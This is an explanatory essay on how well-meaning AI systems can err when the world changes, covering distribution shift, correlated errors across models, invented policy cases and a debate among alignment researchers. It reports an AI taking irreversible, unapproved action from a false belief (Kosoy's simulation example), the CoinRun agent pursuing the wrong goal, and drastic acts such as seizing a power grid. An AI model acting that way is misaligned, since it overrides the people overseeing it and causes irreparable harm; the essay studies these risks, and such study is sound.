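# How well-meaning AI could fail in unprecedented situations as AI changes the world

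## Honest mistakes, new situations and how AI can create them

An AI system that is trying to help people can still harm them with bad advice or a bad action if the world has changed since its training data was collected. Many AI safety researchers treat such honest mistakes as a different problem from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The mistakes could become more serious as people hand larger decisions to AI systems. They could also become more frequent, because AI is now helping to change the economy, science and politics, and those changes may help make its training outdated.

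Human advisers run into the same difficulty. Inuit elders in the Canadian Arctic have long read the sky to tell hunters whether they can travel safely. They learned as children, when adults sent them outside every morning and then questioned them until they could describe wind and cloud in detail. *Changes in weather persistence* (Weatherhead, Gearheard and Barry, 2010) quotes Qaqqasiq, an elder in Nunavut, who said in 2001, "My predictions used to work". Qaqqasiq used to advise younger people whether to go out, but had stopped because the weather had become too unpredictable. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Inuit, scientific observations illuminate Arctic change*, a cloud scattered by the wind once meant that a storm was a day away, but now the storm may arrive within an hour.

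The measurements only partly support the elders. Weatherhead and her co-authors used 50 years of hourly temperatures from the community of Baker Lake to calculate how closely each day's departure from normal followed the previous day's. For June afternoons, the correlation stayed near 0.8 for decades, then dropped around the time the elders say their skills began to fail. Records from Clyde River, where people report the same trouble, gave little support, and the elders acknowledge that some traditional skill has weakened. Still, the case has the main elements of the problem: a sincere adviser, long training, and signs that no longer mean what they used to. Fortunately, Qaqqasiq noticed the change, whereas an adviser who hadn't would have kept sending people out.

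### Motive and ability

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it fails. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he used the more specific name "intent alignment." His example is an assistant who goes to buy apples because they believe their employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned under Christiano's definition, and better information would make them more useful but not more aligned. An aligned AI may likewise misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

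Harm of this sort is a competence failure, in which the AI means well but is mistaken about the world, its instructions or its own abilities. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, draws the same distinction between goals and competence, using a rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre opponents. The program tries to win, as its designer wanted, but plays badly. Saying that an AI is "trying" or "meaning well" need not imply that it has feelings. Dung, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, says that a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people to predict, understand or control its behaviour.

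A rough way to tell an honest mistake from a wrong goal is to correct the system's beliefs and watch what it does. The assistant who hears about the oranges buys oranges, whereas a system with a wrong goal would use the correction to pursue that goal. The test does not settle every case. An AI that infers what people want by observing them might have such a poor model of human behaviour that it arrives at an entirely wrong aim. It could be described as trying to help but holding a false belief, or as pursuing something else, and Christiano conceded that his definition is imprecise. Researchers also dispute his view that competence is the less urgent half of the problem.

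Good motives do not limit how much damage an AI can do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI need not be conscious or hostile to cause a catastrophe, since unexpected generalisation or unsafe institutional incentives can produce dangerous behaviour. They also caution that research can show that a failure mode exists without establishing any probability of extinction.

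### Distribution shift

A typical prediction model learns from pairs, each made up of an input x (what the model receives) and an outcome y (what it should predict). Write P_train(x, y) for the probabilities with which such pairs arose when people collected the training data, and P_use(x, y) for the probabilities that hold where the model is at work. Distribution shift is a difference between the two:

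P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) splits the joint probability of an input x and an outcome y into two factors, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x). Either factor can change, which means a change in how often each input occurs, P(x), or in how likely each outcome is for a given input, P(y | x).

When only P(x) changes, the inputs change but the rules stay the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that controls traffic signals based on the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic grows, the network will receive counts that were rare or absent in training and will have to extrapolate, which it may do badly. An engineer can detect this shift by comparing the new counts with the old ones.

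A change in P(y | x) is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as with the scattered cloud. This kind of change is harder to notice because the inputs can look the same as before. Suppose that in the old record a storm came within an hour on 10 of 200 mornings with such a cloud, or 5%. The climate then changes so that a storm comes on 80 of 200, or 40%, while the cloud appears as often as before and looks the same. An adviser who relies on the old record will still say 5%, and with full confidence, because 200 cases are a good number and this morning resembles all of them. The morning is nevertheless out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the training situations in a way that matters for the decision.

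A check that uses only inputs cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on those inputs if the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why. Any such check is some function T(x), so if P(x) stays the same, the distribution of T(x) does too, even if P(y | x) has changed. Detecting the change requires outcomes or knowledge from some other source.

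The limit also applies to sophisticated monitors. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built an alarm for prior-fitted networks, which are models that make predictions from tables of data after pretraining on millions of synthetic datasets. They prove that when new inputs come from the old input distribution, the probability of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen alarm level and K is the number of calibration rounds. This bound limits false alarms, but it also applies when the input distribution stays the same and the relation between inputs and outcomes reverses. With an alarm level of 5% and 99 calibration rounds (invented figures), the alarm would go off after such a reversal at most 6% of the time.

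Why would a relation change at all? Often because the inputs leave something out. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) traces the changed relations common in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, and contrasts them with image recognition, where human labels stay consistent from one picture to another. Let z stand for the missing variable. Then

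P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

and P(y | x) can change when only P(z | x) does. In the Arctic case z might be the state of the lowest few kilometres of air, which snow melt may have disrupted at Baker Lake; Weatherhead and her co-authors offer this as a possible explanation and no more. If it is right, the physics that leads from cloud and air to storm has not changed. An adviser who understood that physics and could measure the air would have kept giving good advice, and this is one reason why people disagree about how a more capable AI would fare.

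### Degrees of novelty, and what a decision-maker can be unsure about

A situation can be new to an AI in several senses. Some events are rare, and the training data contain too few examples to teach the AI much. Others were possible when the data were made but happen to be missing. An event with a 1% chance of occurring each year has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of being absent from a 50-year record, so its absence is weak evidence that it cannot happen. Still other events could not have happened when the data were made. For example, no job application from 2015 contains a letter that a language model tailored to the vacancy at one click. More data from the same period would help with rare events and might supply the missing ones, but could not include events that were impossible then. An unprecedented situation is one that had not occurred, or could not have occurred, at training time.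 To handle it, an AI must reason from more general knowledge, find out something new, or leave the decision to someone else.

Uncertainty can also come from different sources, including chance and ignorance. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and a second has a bias that could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for each. The uncertainty about the fair coin is all chance, so a thousand tosses will not reduce it. Part of the uncertainty about the second coin comes from not knowing its bias. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is 1/4 for both coins, but for the second coin, 1/6 of that comes from chance and 1/12 from ignorance of the bias. Repeated tosses gradually remove the 1/12. An AI that reports only "50%" leaves out which kind of uncertainty it has, and this matters for action because gathering more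 evidence is worthwhile only when it can reduce ignorance.

Both of these are known unknowns, because the decision-maker has a list of possibilities and gives each a probability. Unknown unknowns are possibilities that are not on the list, for instance that somebody has swapped the coin. The standard formula for prediction shows how far this matters. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, slightly shortened, a prior-fitted network approximates

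P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ

where D is the data and each θ is one possible account of how the world produces outcomes. Chance lies inside each account and ignorance lies in the spread across them. Data shift the weight from one account to another, but by Bayes' rule P(θ | D) is proportional to P(D | θ) P(θ), so an account that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the data.

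These networks have such a gap. In pretraining, the solved examples and the cases to predict always come from the same process, so the networks never encounter a process that changed in between. Other researchers have built a version whose pretraining includes processes that evolve. On the 14 datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used, it did not close the gap in performance, and it made results measurably worse on three. Representing a possibility is therefore a first step that may achieve little by itself. Similarly, an AI that sets aside, say, 5% probability for "something I have not thought of" will be less overconfident, but it cannot work out from that 5% what to do.

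### How AI use can cause the shift

Self-induced shift is distribution shift caused by the use of the AI itself. For example, a navigation app might correctly learn that a side street is fast, then recommend it to thousands of drivers at once and fill it with traffic. The app was designed to help drivers and its data were accurate, but they described a city in which few people took its advice. People may also learn what a model rewards and change their behaviour to suit it, which makes the feature the model relied on less informative.

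An AI tool can also make the learned judgment of people and other AI systems unreliable. On Freelancer.com, an online labour platform, workers send employers a short written proposal with each bid. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models came into wide use, a proposal tailored to the job indicated effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete it. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower. After the adoption of language models, tailoring no longer predicted completion among the workers hired. An employer or hiring model that had learned to treat a careful proposal as a sign of a careful worker would have been right for years and then wrong, even though the proposals looked better than before.

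Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around 19 April 2023, when it introduced a tool that writes such letters with one click. Workers used it for 16.8% of all letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by about 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Callbacks measure what employers believed, so the finding on job completion is better evidence that the relation itself had changed.

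The extent of the harm is less clear. Galdin and Silbert's estimate that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often comes from a simulated market in which letters carry no information. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion over the months they observed. They also found that employers, especially experienced ones, adapted within the first month and gave more weight to workers' reputation scores. The case suggests that AI can quickly undermine a signal that good judgment depends on, but that a judge who keeps receiving feedback can also quickly stop trusting that signal. The shift was not self-induced, because the employers did not write the letters. It would have been if one model had both written and ranked the applications.

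### Three views

Some people think well-meaning AI is likely to make serious mistakes in new situations, because AI will change the world faster than training data can record. Situations will still look familiar after they have changed, and many people will act on the same mistaken advice. Others expect a capable, well-meaning AI to cope. It would know that its knowledge has a cutoff date, look for what has changed, and ask before doing anything it could not undo. A third group does not want to depend on either forecast, and would design AI to avoid poorly understood actions or hand the decision to a person when the situation is too unfamiliar.

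Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can inform, such as whether the world can change faster than developers retrain their models, and whether a model's predictions stay valid once people act on them. It is also unclear whether an AI can estimate how old its knowledge is, or detect when its judgment no longer applies, since the relation between inputs and outcomes may change while the inputs look the same. The benefits of caution need evidence too, because an AI that rates every unfamiliar action lower may be safer or merely less useful, and holding back in an emergency can be the harmful choice. Handing a decision to people helps only if they judge unprecedented situations better than the AI does.

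## The case that a well-meaning AI will fail as AI changes the world

The argument that well-meaning AI will do serious harm does not depend on bad motives, or even on the AI being less intelligent than people. Its strongest version has five premises:

1. Some situations that an AI will meet cannot be in any training set, because they were impossible when people collected the data.
2. In some of those situations, the training data fit several responses and do not determine which one is right.
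3. Wide use of AI changes the world, and so produces such situations faster.
4. Many copies of one model, and to some extent different models, make the same error at once.
5. Some errors are beyond repair.

If all five hold, a widely used AI will eventually make an honest mistake that appears in many places before anyone can correct it, and some of the harm will be permanent.

Parts of the argument need only logic. The reason given in the first premise is true by definition, and a set of examples can fit several rules that give different answers for the next case. Identical copies of a model must give identical answers to identical inputs if there is no randomness. Other parts need evidence: how many important situations are really new, how much AI adds to their number, whether models from different companies fail together, and whether people could repair the damage.

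### What the training data leave open

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface holding only mugs and ingredients. One day there is also a vase. Nothing in the robot's training shows whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Good intentions do not help, because the robot may want to do what its owner wants and still have no information about what its owner wants done with vases.

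Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training data would fix the example, but he argues that developers cannot list everything in advance. Some gaps are avoidable, though. Plaut cites a US investigation which found that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. People already crossed roads that way, so the developers could have prepared for it.

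A system can also learn the wrong rule without anyone noticing, if the right rule would produce the same behaviour throughout training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour. The agent learned to collect the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still jumping gaps and avoiding enemies.

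In the same way, an ordinary concept can work well within one picture of the world but stop picking out a single thing when the world changes and a new picture is needed. AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering". For example, an employee has usually been someone who works for one firm, takes direction from a manager, and lives on the wage. Suppose that everyone in the training data has all three features or none. Three features can combine in eight ways, but only two appear in the data. A rule could count each of the other six combinations as an employee or not, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit every example, and more records from the same economy would not rule any of them out.

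Suppose a company tells its AI to consult employees before changing working hours. But much of the work is now done by people who each supervise AI agents for five firms and take their instructions from software. To decide whether they count as employees, the AI has to choose one of the 64 rules, and it can't work out which from the old cases. "Consent" could become ambiguous too. It used to mean that a person had read a request, understood it and felt free to refuse. If someone's AI assistant accepts the terms for them, or a company's AI tries hundreds of wordings until they say yes, they have consented in one sense but not in another. Asking people what they meant may not settle the matter because, as computer engineer Wei Dai has warned, their own values may be unreliable in situations unlike those that shaped them.

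AI is already creating small unprecedented situations, such as tailored job applications no longer indicating effort. An AI that invents new materials or forms of business would create larger ones. The argument requires only that some such situations arise, but it is much stronger if they arise faster than developers can update their models.

### Making the same mistake everywhere

Suppose 1,000 organisations face the same new problem, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 10 will be wrong, and hardly ever more than 25, so the rest can notice the errors and help. If all 1,000 follow one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none are wrong and a 1% chance that all are. The average number of errors is still 10, but if the model is wrong, there may be no organisation left to notice the error.

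Algorithmic monoculture is a whole field's reliance on one algorithm, named by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock. Decision-makers who all use the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone.

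Using models from several companies would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

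Random choice is an unfair comparison, though, because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong answer. They also measured how similar the two models' writing was by how much smaller their texts became when compressed together rather than separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. That difference is much less dramatic than 60% against 33%. But the correction may remove too much, because it counts agreement on a wrong answer that every model tends to choose as chance, and these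 are the errors that would appear everywhere at once.

Better models do not seem to solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They used the measure

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models give the same answer, taking account of how much probability each puts on every option, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. The correction is necessary because accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Even so, κ rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend.

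The pattern also appears in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, with an average correlation of ρ = 0.56 between their errors. The amount of independent information in n judges is roughly

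n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which for these three gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Anyone who treats agreement among the three as three separate confirmations is therefore overconfident.

Taking a vote among several models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting had similar limits in programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers 12 models and 224 problems, voting brought less than half the improvement it would have if the models had failed independently.

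All of these tests use questions with known answers, whereas the argument is about unprecedented situations. Forecasting future events is closer to that. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The models also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. However, the correlation exaggerates how alike the models are, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

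Shared origins also don't always lead to shared failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how often every system fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen by chance. In a made-up example, if three systems each failed 10% of people independently, all three would fail 0.1%, so an observed 2% would give a ratio of 20. The researchers were surprised that building several systems on one large pretrained model did not always raise the ratio. Much depended on how they adapted the model to each task. Hossain and colleagues likewise found error correlations of only 0.36–0.39 between two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds as the only difference. Exact copies should be more alike than that, but copies in use also receive different instructions and information.

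Some researchers doubt that monoculture is bad on balance. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter a co-author of the 2021 proof, warn against settling the question by a quick analogy with crops. They also doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that every employer or lender will reject the same person. The hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues give mixed results. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75^20) if the firms had ranked people at random, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. When the firms then competed to fill vacancies, applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more if every firm used the same model. Firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate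 but also more correlated.

So sharing a good model can be worth it when the errors are small and people can correct them, but less so when an error is irreparable. Plaut prefers "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can make up for some things they cannot undo. A new vase can usually make up for a broken one, but not if the broken one held a parent's ashes. Repair also often depends on somebody who did not make the mistake, such as a second hospital or another country's regulator, but they may have followed the same advice.

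### Three constructed cases

The following cases and their figures are invented. In each, the AI is trying to help and gives advice that would have been good a few years earlier.

A finance ministry asks an AI to forecast tax revenue. For decades, a national income of 1,000 has consisted of 600 in wages, taxed at 30%, and 400 in capital income such as profits and rents, taxed at 15%. Revenue has been 180 + 60 = 240, so the AI has learned that revenue is 24% of income. Businesses then replace many workers with AI. Income rises to 1,100, but wages fall to 500 while capital income rises to 600. The AI forecasts revenue of 264, and the ministry promises the extra 24 to pensioners, but actual revenue is still 150 + 90 = 240. The forecast depended on wages staying a stable share of income. A lasting change in a relation that a model treats as fixed is called a structural break. Forecasting the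 two taxes separately would have avoided this mistake, but that method relies on owners of capital continuing to pay 15%, even though they can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move wages. Lenders who check the forecast with a different model trained on the same decades may well get the same wrong number.

In the second case, a chemistry laboratory uses an AI to review the safety of planned experiments. Chemists used to make small changes to known compounds, so a new compound was usually about as dangerous as its nearest known relative. Now an AI design tool proposes compounds with no close relatives, and automated equipment makes them. The reviewer still looks up the nearest relative, finds a distant one that is harmless, and approves the experiment, even though such a distant resemblance doesn't reliably predict danger. Running more experiments also leads to more mistakes.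 If the laboratory made 50 new compounds a year and 1 in 1,000 approvals was mistaken, it could expect one dangerous mistake every 20 years. At 20,000 compounds a year, it could expect 20 a year at the same error rate, and 200 if the rate had risen tenfold.

In the political case, an election law makes campaigns publish any message they send to more than 10,000 voters, so that opponents and journalists can answer it. One campaign uses AI to hold two million private conversations, each worded for the individual voter. Officials ask their own AI adviser whether the campaign has broken the law. It replies that no message reached 10,000 people, which is true. But the legislators had assumed that persuading many people meant repeating the same words to them, because writing took human time. "Message" could now mean a particular text or the argument behind two million texts. The legislators never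 had to decide whether the law should cover private conversations, so an adviser that extended it to them might be serving the law's purpose or might be exposing exchanges the legislators would have wanted to protect.

### The weakest premise

The most questionable premise is that the training data don't determine the right response. That is true of a robot that has seen only mugs and ingredients. But an AI trained on a large part of human writing will have learned that people rarely want their vases broken. It will also reject most of the 64 rules about employees as absurd, and it can ask its owner about the rest.

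Plaut accepts that AI systems sometimes generalise correctly to new situations, but argues that an AI cannot resolve some ambiguities without more information, so it has to recognise when it needs to ask. People cannot check every action as the number of AI systems grows, and they may respond too slowly. A second AI could do the checking, but it could also misjudge the new situation.

Greater intelligence might not remove the problem. The essay *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, from January 2025, argues that what matters about intelligence is knowing how to do things, and that people and machines learn this largely by trying and failing. Books reduce the number of failures needed, but most of what they contain came from earlier attempts. For something radically new, there are no earlier attempts to learn from. There is always a harder problem, so a more capable system would attempt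 things at the edge of its greater abilities, where its mistakes could do more damage. One worry in the essay is that a superintelligent AI could kill people by accident while attempting very advanced physics.

Readers of the essay raised good objections. One thought that existing data contain so much unused know-how that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how to do many things nobody has tried. Another expected an extremely intelligent AI to make almost no mistakes, because it would use simulations. A simulation may consist of millions of identical parts that follow the same few rules, so it takes relatively little data to get the rules right, and the simulation can then show what happens in situations nobody has observed. This seems convincing for atoms and molecules, but less so for the election law, where the difficulty is that nobody had decided what the law should cover. The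 same reader made an exception for AI systems more intelligent than the one running the simulation, since simulating them would amount to building them. In a world that AI is changing quickly, such systems could be among the most important things to predict.

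## The case that a capable, well-meaning AI will cope

A good assistant notices when a request is unclear, finds out what has changed, and checks before throwing away something that might matter. An AI that is aligned in Paul Christiano's sense tries to do what its user wants, including when it decides whether to ask a question, so it has to weigh how important the decision is, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. Christiano accepts that the AI might misjudge this and stay silent when it should have asked.

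Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, responded to Christiano's 2018 proposal by dividing the problem of building helpful AI into motivation and competence. He argued that motivation is the urgent part, because he thought the mistakes of an AI that is trying to help were much less likely to cause human extinction. He could also easily imagine a person who sincerely tries to help, but not one who works out the best possible behaviour for a given goal. If developers instead wrote down a goal for a powerful system to pursue, a slight error in the goal could be disastrous, whereas a slightly incompetent helper would probably cause only small problems.

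Shah therefore hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later. Developers already have commercial reasons to make AI more competent, so that part of the problem should shrink with ordinary progress. The view doesn't promise perfect safety, which Christiano pointed out would require a perfect understanding of physics and of every moral fact that might matter.

### Why an uncertain helper asks

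An assistance game is a formal model of this hope. A person and an AI share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, which the AI does not know. The AI assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

Take Plaut's coffee robot and the vase, with invented numbers. Pushing the vase aside saves time but breaks it. If the owner doesn't care about the vase, the result is worth 1 to them. If it is precious, they end up 50 worse off, even after counting the time saved. Let p be the probability that it is precious and c the cost of interrupting the owner. The robot's expected payoffs are:

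- pushing the vase: (1 − p) − 50p
- leaving it alone: 0
- asking, then pushing only if the owner doesn't mind: (1 − p) − c

With p = 10%, pushing is worth −4.1 and asking is worth 0.9 − c, so the robot should ask unless the interruption costs more than 0.9. More generally, if U is the value of an action to the person,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is what the AI can expect if it learns U before deciding, and the right side is what it can expect if it decides now. A free and truthful answer never makes the AI worse off on average, so a well-meaning AI has a reason to ask even without a rule about being careful.

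This result depends, though, on the robot's probabilities and the accuracy of the owner's answers. If the robot thinks the probability p that the vase is precious is only 0.1%, and the penalty for asking is 0.1, it pushes, because pushing has an expected value of 0.949 and asking 0.899. If it has never considered that a vase could be precious, p is zero and it sees no benefit in asking, however small the penalty. If p is 10% and asking has no penalty, but the owner answers wrongly in a fraction e of cases, a robot that trusts the answers gets 0.9 − 5.9e on average. That is worse than leaving the vase alone once e exceeds about 15%.

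Shah describes assistance games as a toy setting. He hopes that a real AI with good motives would also learn about people's preferences and ask questions, even without the game's stronger assumptions, such as fixed human preferences. The AI would still need to assign reasonable probabilities, so this hope depends partly on how well calibrated it is.

### Which actions need permission?

Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their own values and put off irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Wei Dai disagreed that motivation was the only urgent part, and asked how an AI could know which actions are high-impact before it knows what people value. Whether an action is reversible also depends on values, because reversing it means undoing the effects that matter. For example, someone who cares only about preventing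 suffering might think they should spend all their money on stopping space colonisation, and would see spending it on anything else as an irreversible loss. An AI that is slightly unsure about people's values can avoid whatever would be drastic under any plausible view, but if it is very unsure, almost every action is drastic under some view.

Shah replied that the AI doesn't need an exact definition as long as it can predict which actions would seem crazy to people and gets approval for those, much as most employees know which decisions to take to their manager. Alex Turner, who was working on a measure of impact, added that an AI can penalise actions that greatly change its ability to achieve a range of goals, even randomly chosen ones. Taking over a power grid would change its ability to achieve almost anything, so the AI could recognise this as drastic without knowing what people want.

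These are good answers for actions that look extreme, but they help less with honest mistakes in a changed world, which can look routine. In the three constructed cases above, the AI forecast tax revenue, approved a laboratory experiment and answered a legal question, none of which would have seemed crazy. An employee's sense of what needs approval also comes from experience and can go out of date. Turner's measure has a similar gap, because breaking a vase that holds a parent's ashes changes the AI's abilities no more than breaking any other vase.

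Dai also doubted that people would give safe answers. He compared a human to a badly designed AI that has passed tests in only a narrow range of situations. An AI that sincerely tried to help could still give people power faster than they could mature morally, or offer them options they couldn't resist. If they asked it for moral arguments, it might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai thought the AI would have to break an unfamiliar decision into smaller questions that people could safely handle, which itself requires a lot of competence.

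Shah suggested expanding what AI does gradually, so that people have time to work out what they want, and having people be very cautious about approving anything with a large impact. An AI could also learn from history that, for instance, power corrupts. But the future might bring events that nobody could anticipate from the past, and Shah said, "I don't know how to deal with these sorts of unknown unknowns." That is a large concession, because the two views differ most on unprecedented situations.

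Gradual expansion also requires people to control the pace. Dai asked what would happen if cautious AI systems had to compete with less cautious ones, and Shah agreed that this would make the problem harder. He was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate. Dai answered that if people could coordinate that well, they could also delay AI until somebody had solved motivation, so motivation wouldn't be urgent either. Shah thought agreeing on limits for new uses of AI was easier than stopping development already under way. He may be right, but this is a prediction about politics, and good motives in the AI do little to support it.

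Christiano accepted that unwanted changes in human values were a real problem and that he shouldn't use a definition to decide which research matters most. He disagreed with Dai about how large the problem was, and neither had data that could settle it. Christiano guessed that there was more than a one-in-three chance of clearly superhuman AI within the period he was considering, and that badly motivated AI would then destroy about 20% of the future's value, for an expected loss of about 7%. He thought that work on preventing unwanted value changes might be ten times less cost-effective than work on badly motivated AI. Dai thought the risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period.

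### Good intentions and false beliefs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that a well-intentioned mistake can be a sophisticated and catastrophic plan. In her example, an AI called Alpha wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation run by another AI, Beta. If Alpha believes that the user in this simulation would approve an irreversible action, it may take that action in the real world.

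Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but said it would be quite surprising, especially if developers trained the AI to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility. If Alpha could predict that the user would say no and went ahead anyway, it would be hard to argue that it was trying to help. Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict the user's refusal, because its prediction would depend on the same false belief. She also thought that requiring corrigibility meant conceding that good intent was not enough. Shah still saw no argument that the scenario was likely, since the first very capable AI systems might not think about simulations at all. Kosoy answered that work on an unlikely risk can be urgent if the harm is great enough and a solution takes long enough to find.

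Shah's reply seems right about simulations, for which there is little evidence either way. It is less convincing as a general answer, because a more ordinary false belief can also distort the AI's prediction of what people would approve. An AI that thinks the economy still works as it did in its training data will expect the finance minister to approve its forecast, and the minister probably will. But this kind of mistake is less likely to produce an elaborate catastrophic plan, so Shah's claim that incompetence usually leads to small problems may still hold, though it would be weaker if the same AI advised every finance ministry.

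Dai raised a further doubt about whether good intent carries over to new situations. In Dai's example, an AI that imitates a well-meaning person can consult a much more powerful question-answering machine, and it carelessly asks a question that leads the machine to do something terrible. Shah saw this as a competence failure by the imitator, but Christiano said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. On this account, a system can be aligned in some situations and not in others, so good behaviour in familiar situations is only partial evidence that it will even mean well in unprecedented ones.

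### Do mistakes shrink as models improve?

Dai also worried that, before AI becomes very capable, an AI that understands people less well than a human assistant does would have to refuse many tasks or make more mistakes. Christiano replied that such an AI would not necessarily be more dangerous, because understanding the user is only one of many things that affect safety. It therefore matters how mistakes change as models improve, including whether the remaining ones are easy to correct.

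Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this in research that involved Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. They define a model's incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose a model writes code that passes a software test in a fraction p of attempts and fails it in the rest. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. Over many tests, incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt would succeed if repeated.

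The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Some of this could be because harder questions take longer, but when the researchers compared attempts at the same question or software task, the longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

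Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions, which supports the claim that competence grows with ordinary progress. The larger models also became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones variance made up a constant or growing share of the error, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

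This is fairly good news for Christiano and Shah, since consistently pursuing a wrong goal would show up as bias. Variance is also easier to reduce than bias, because averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini using up to 32 attempts. For example, if squared bias were 0.04 and variance 0.16 (invented figures), averaging 16 attempts would cut the error from 0.20 to 0.05. But an AI that acts in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again, so the researchers expect some failures to resemble industrial accidents.

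However, a changed world can produce errors that averaging does not remove. An AI that learned that tax revenue is 24% of income may give the same wrong forecast on all 16 attempts. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective in their tasks closely matched what people intended. They warn that where the two differ, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve and other errors disappear. Their multiple-choice questions also came from established benchmarks, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. The results are therefore better evidence about how models fail at difficult tasks than about whether they cope with unprecedented situations.

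### A result that would support the optimistic view

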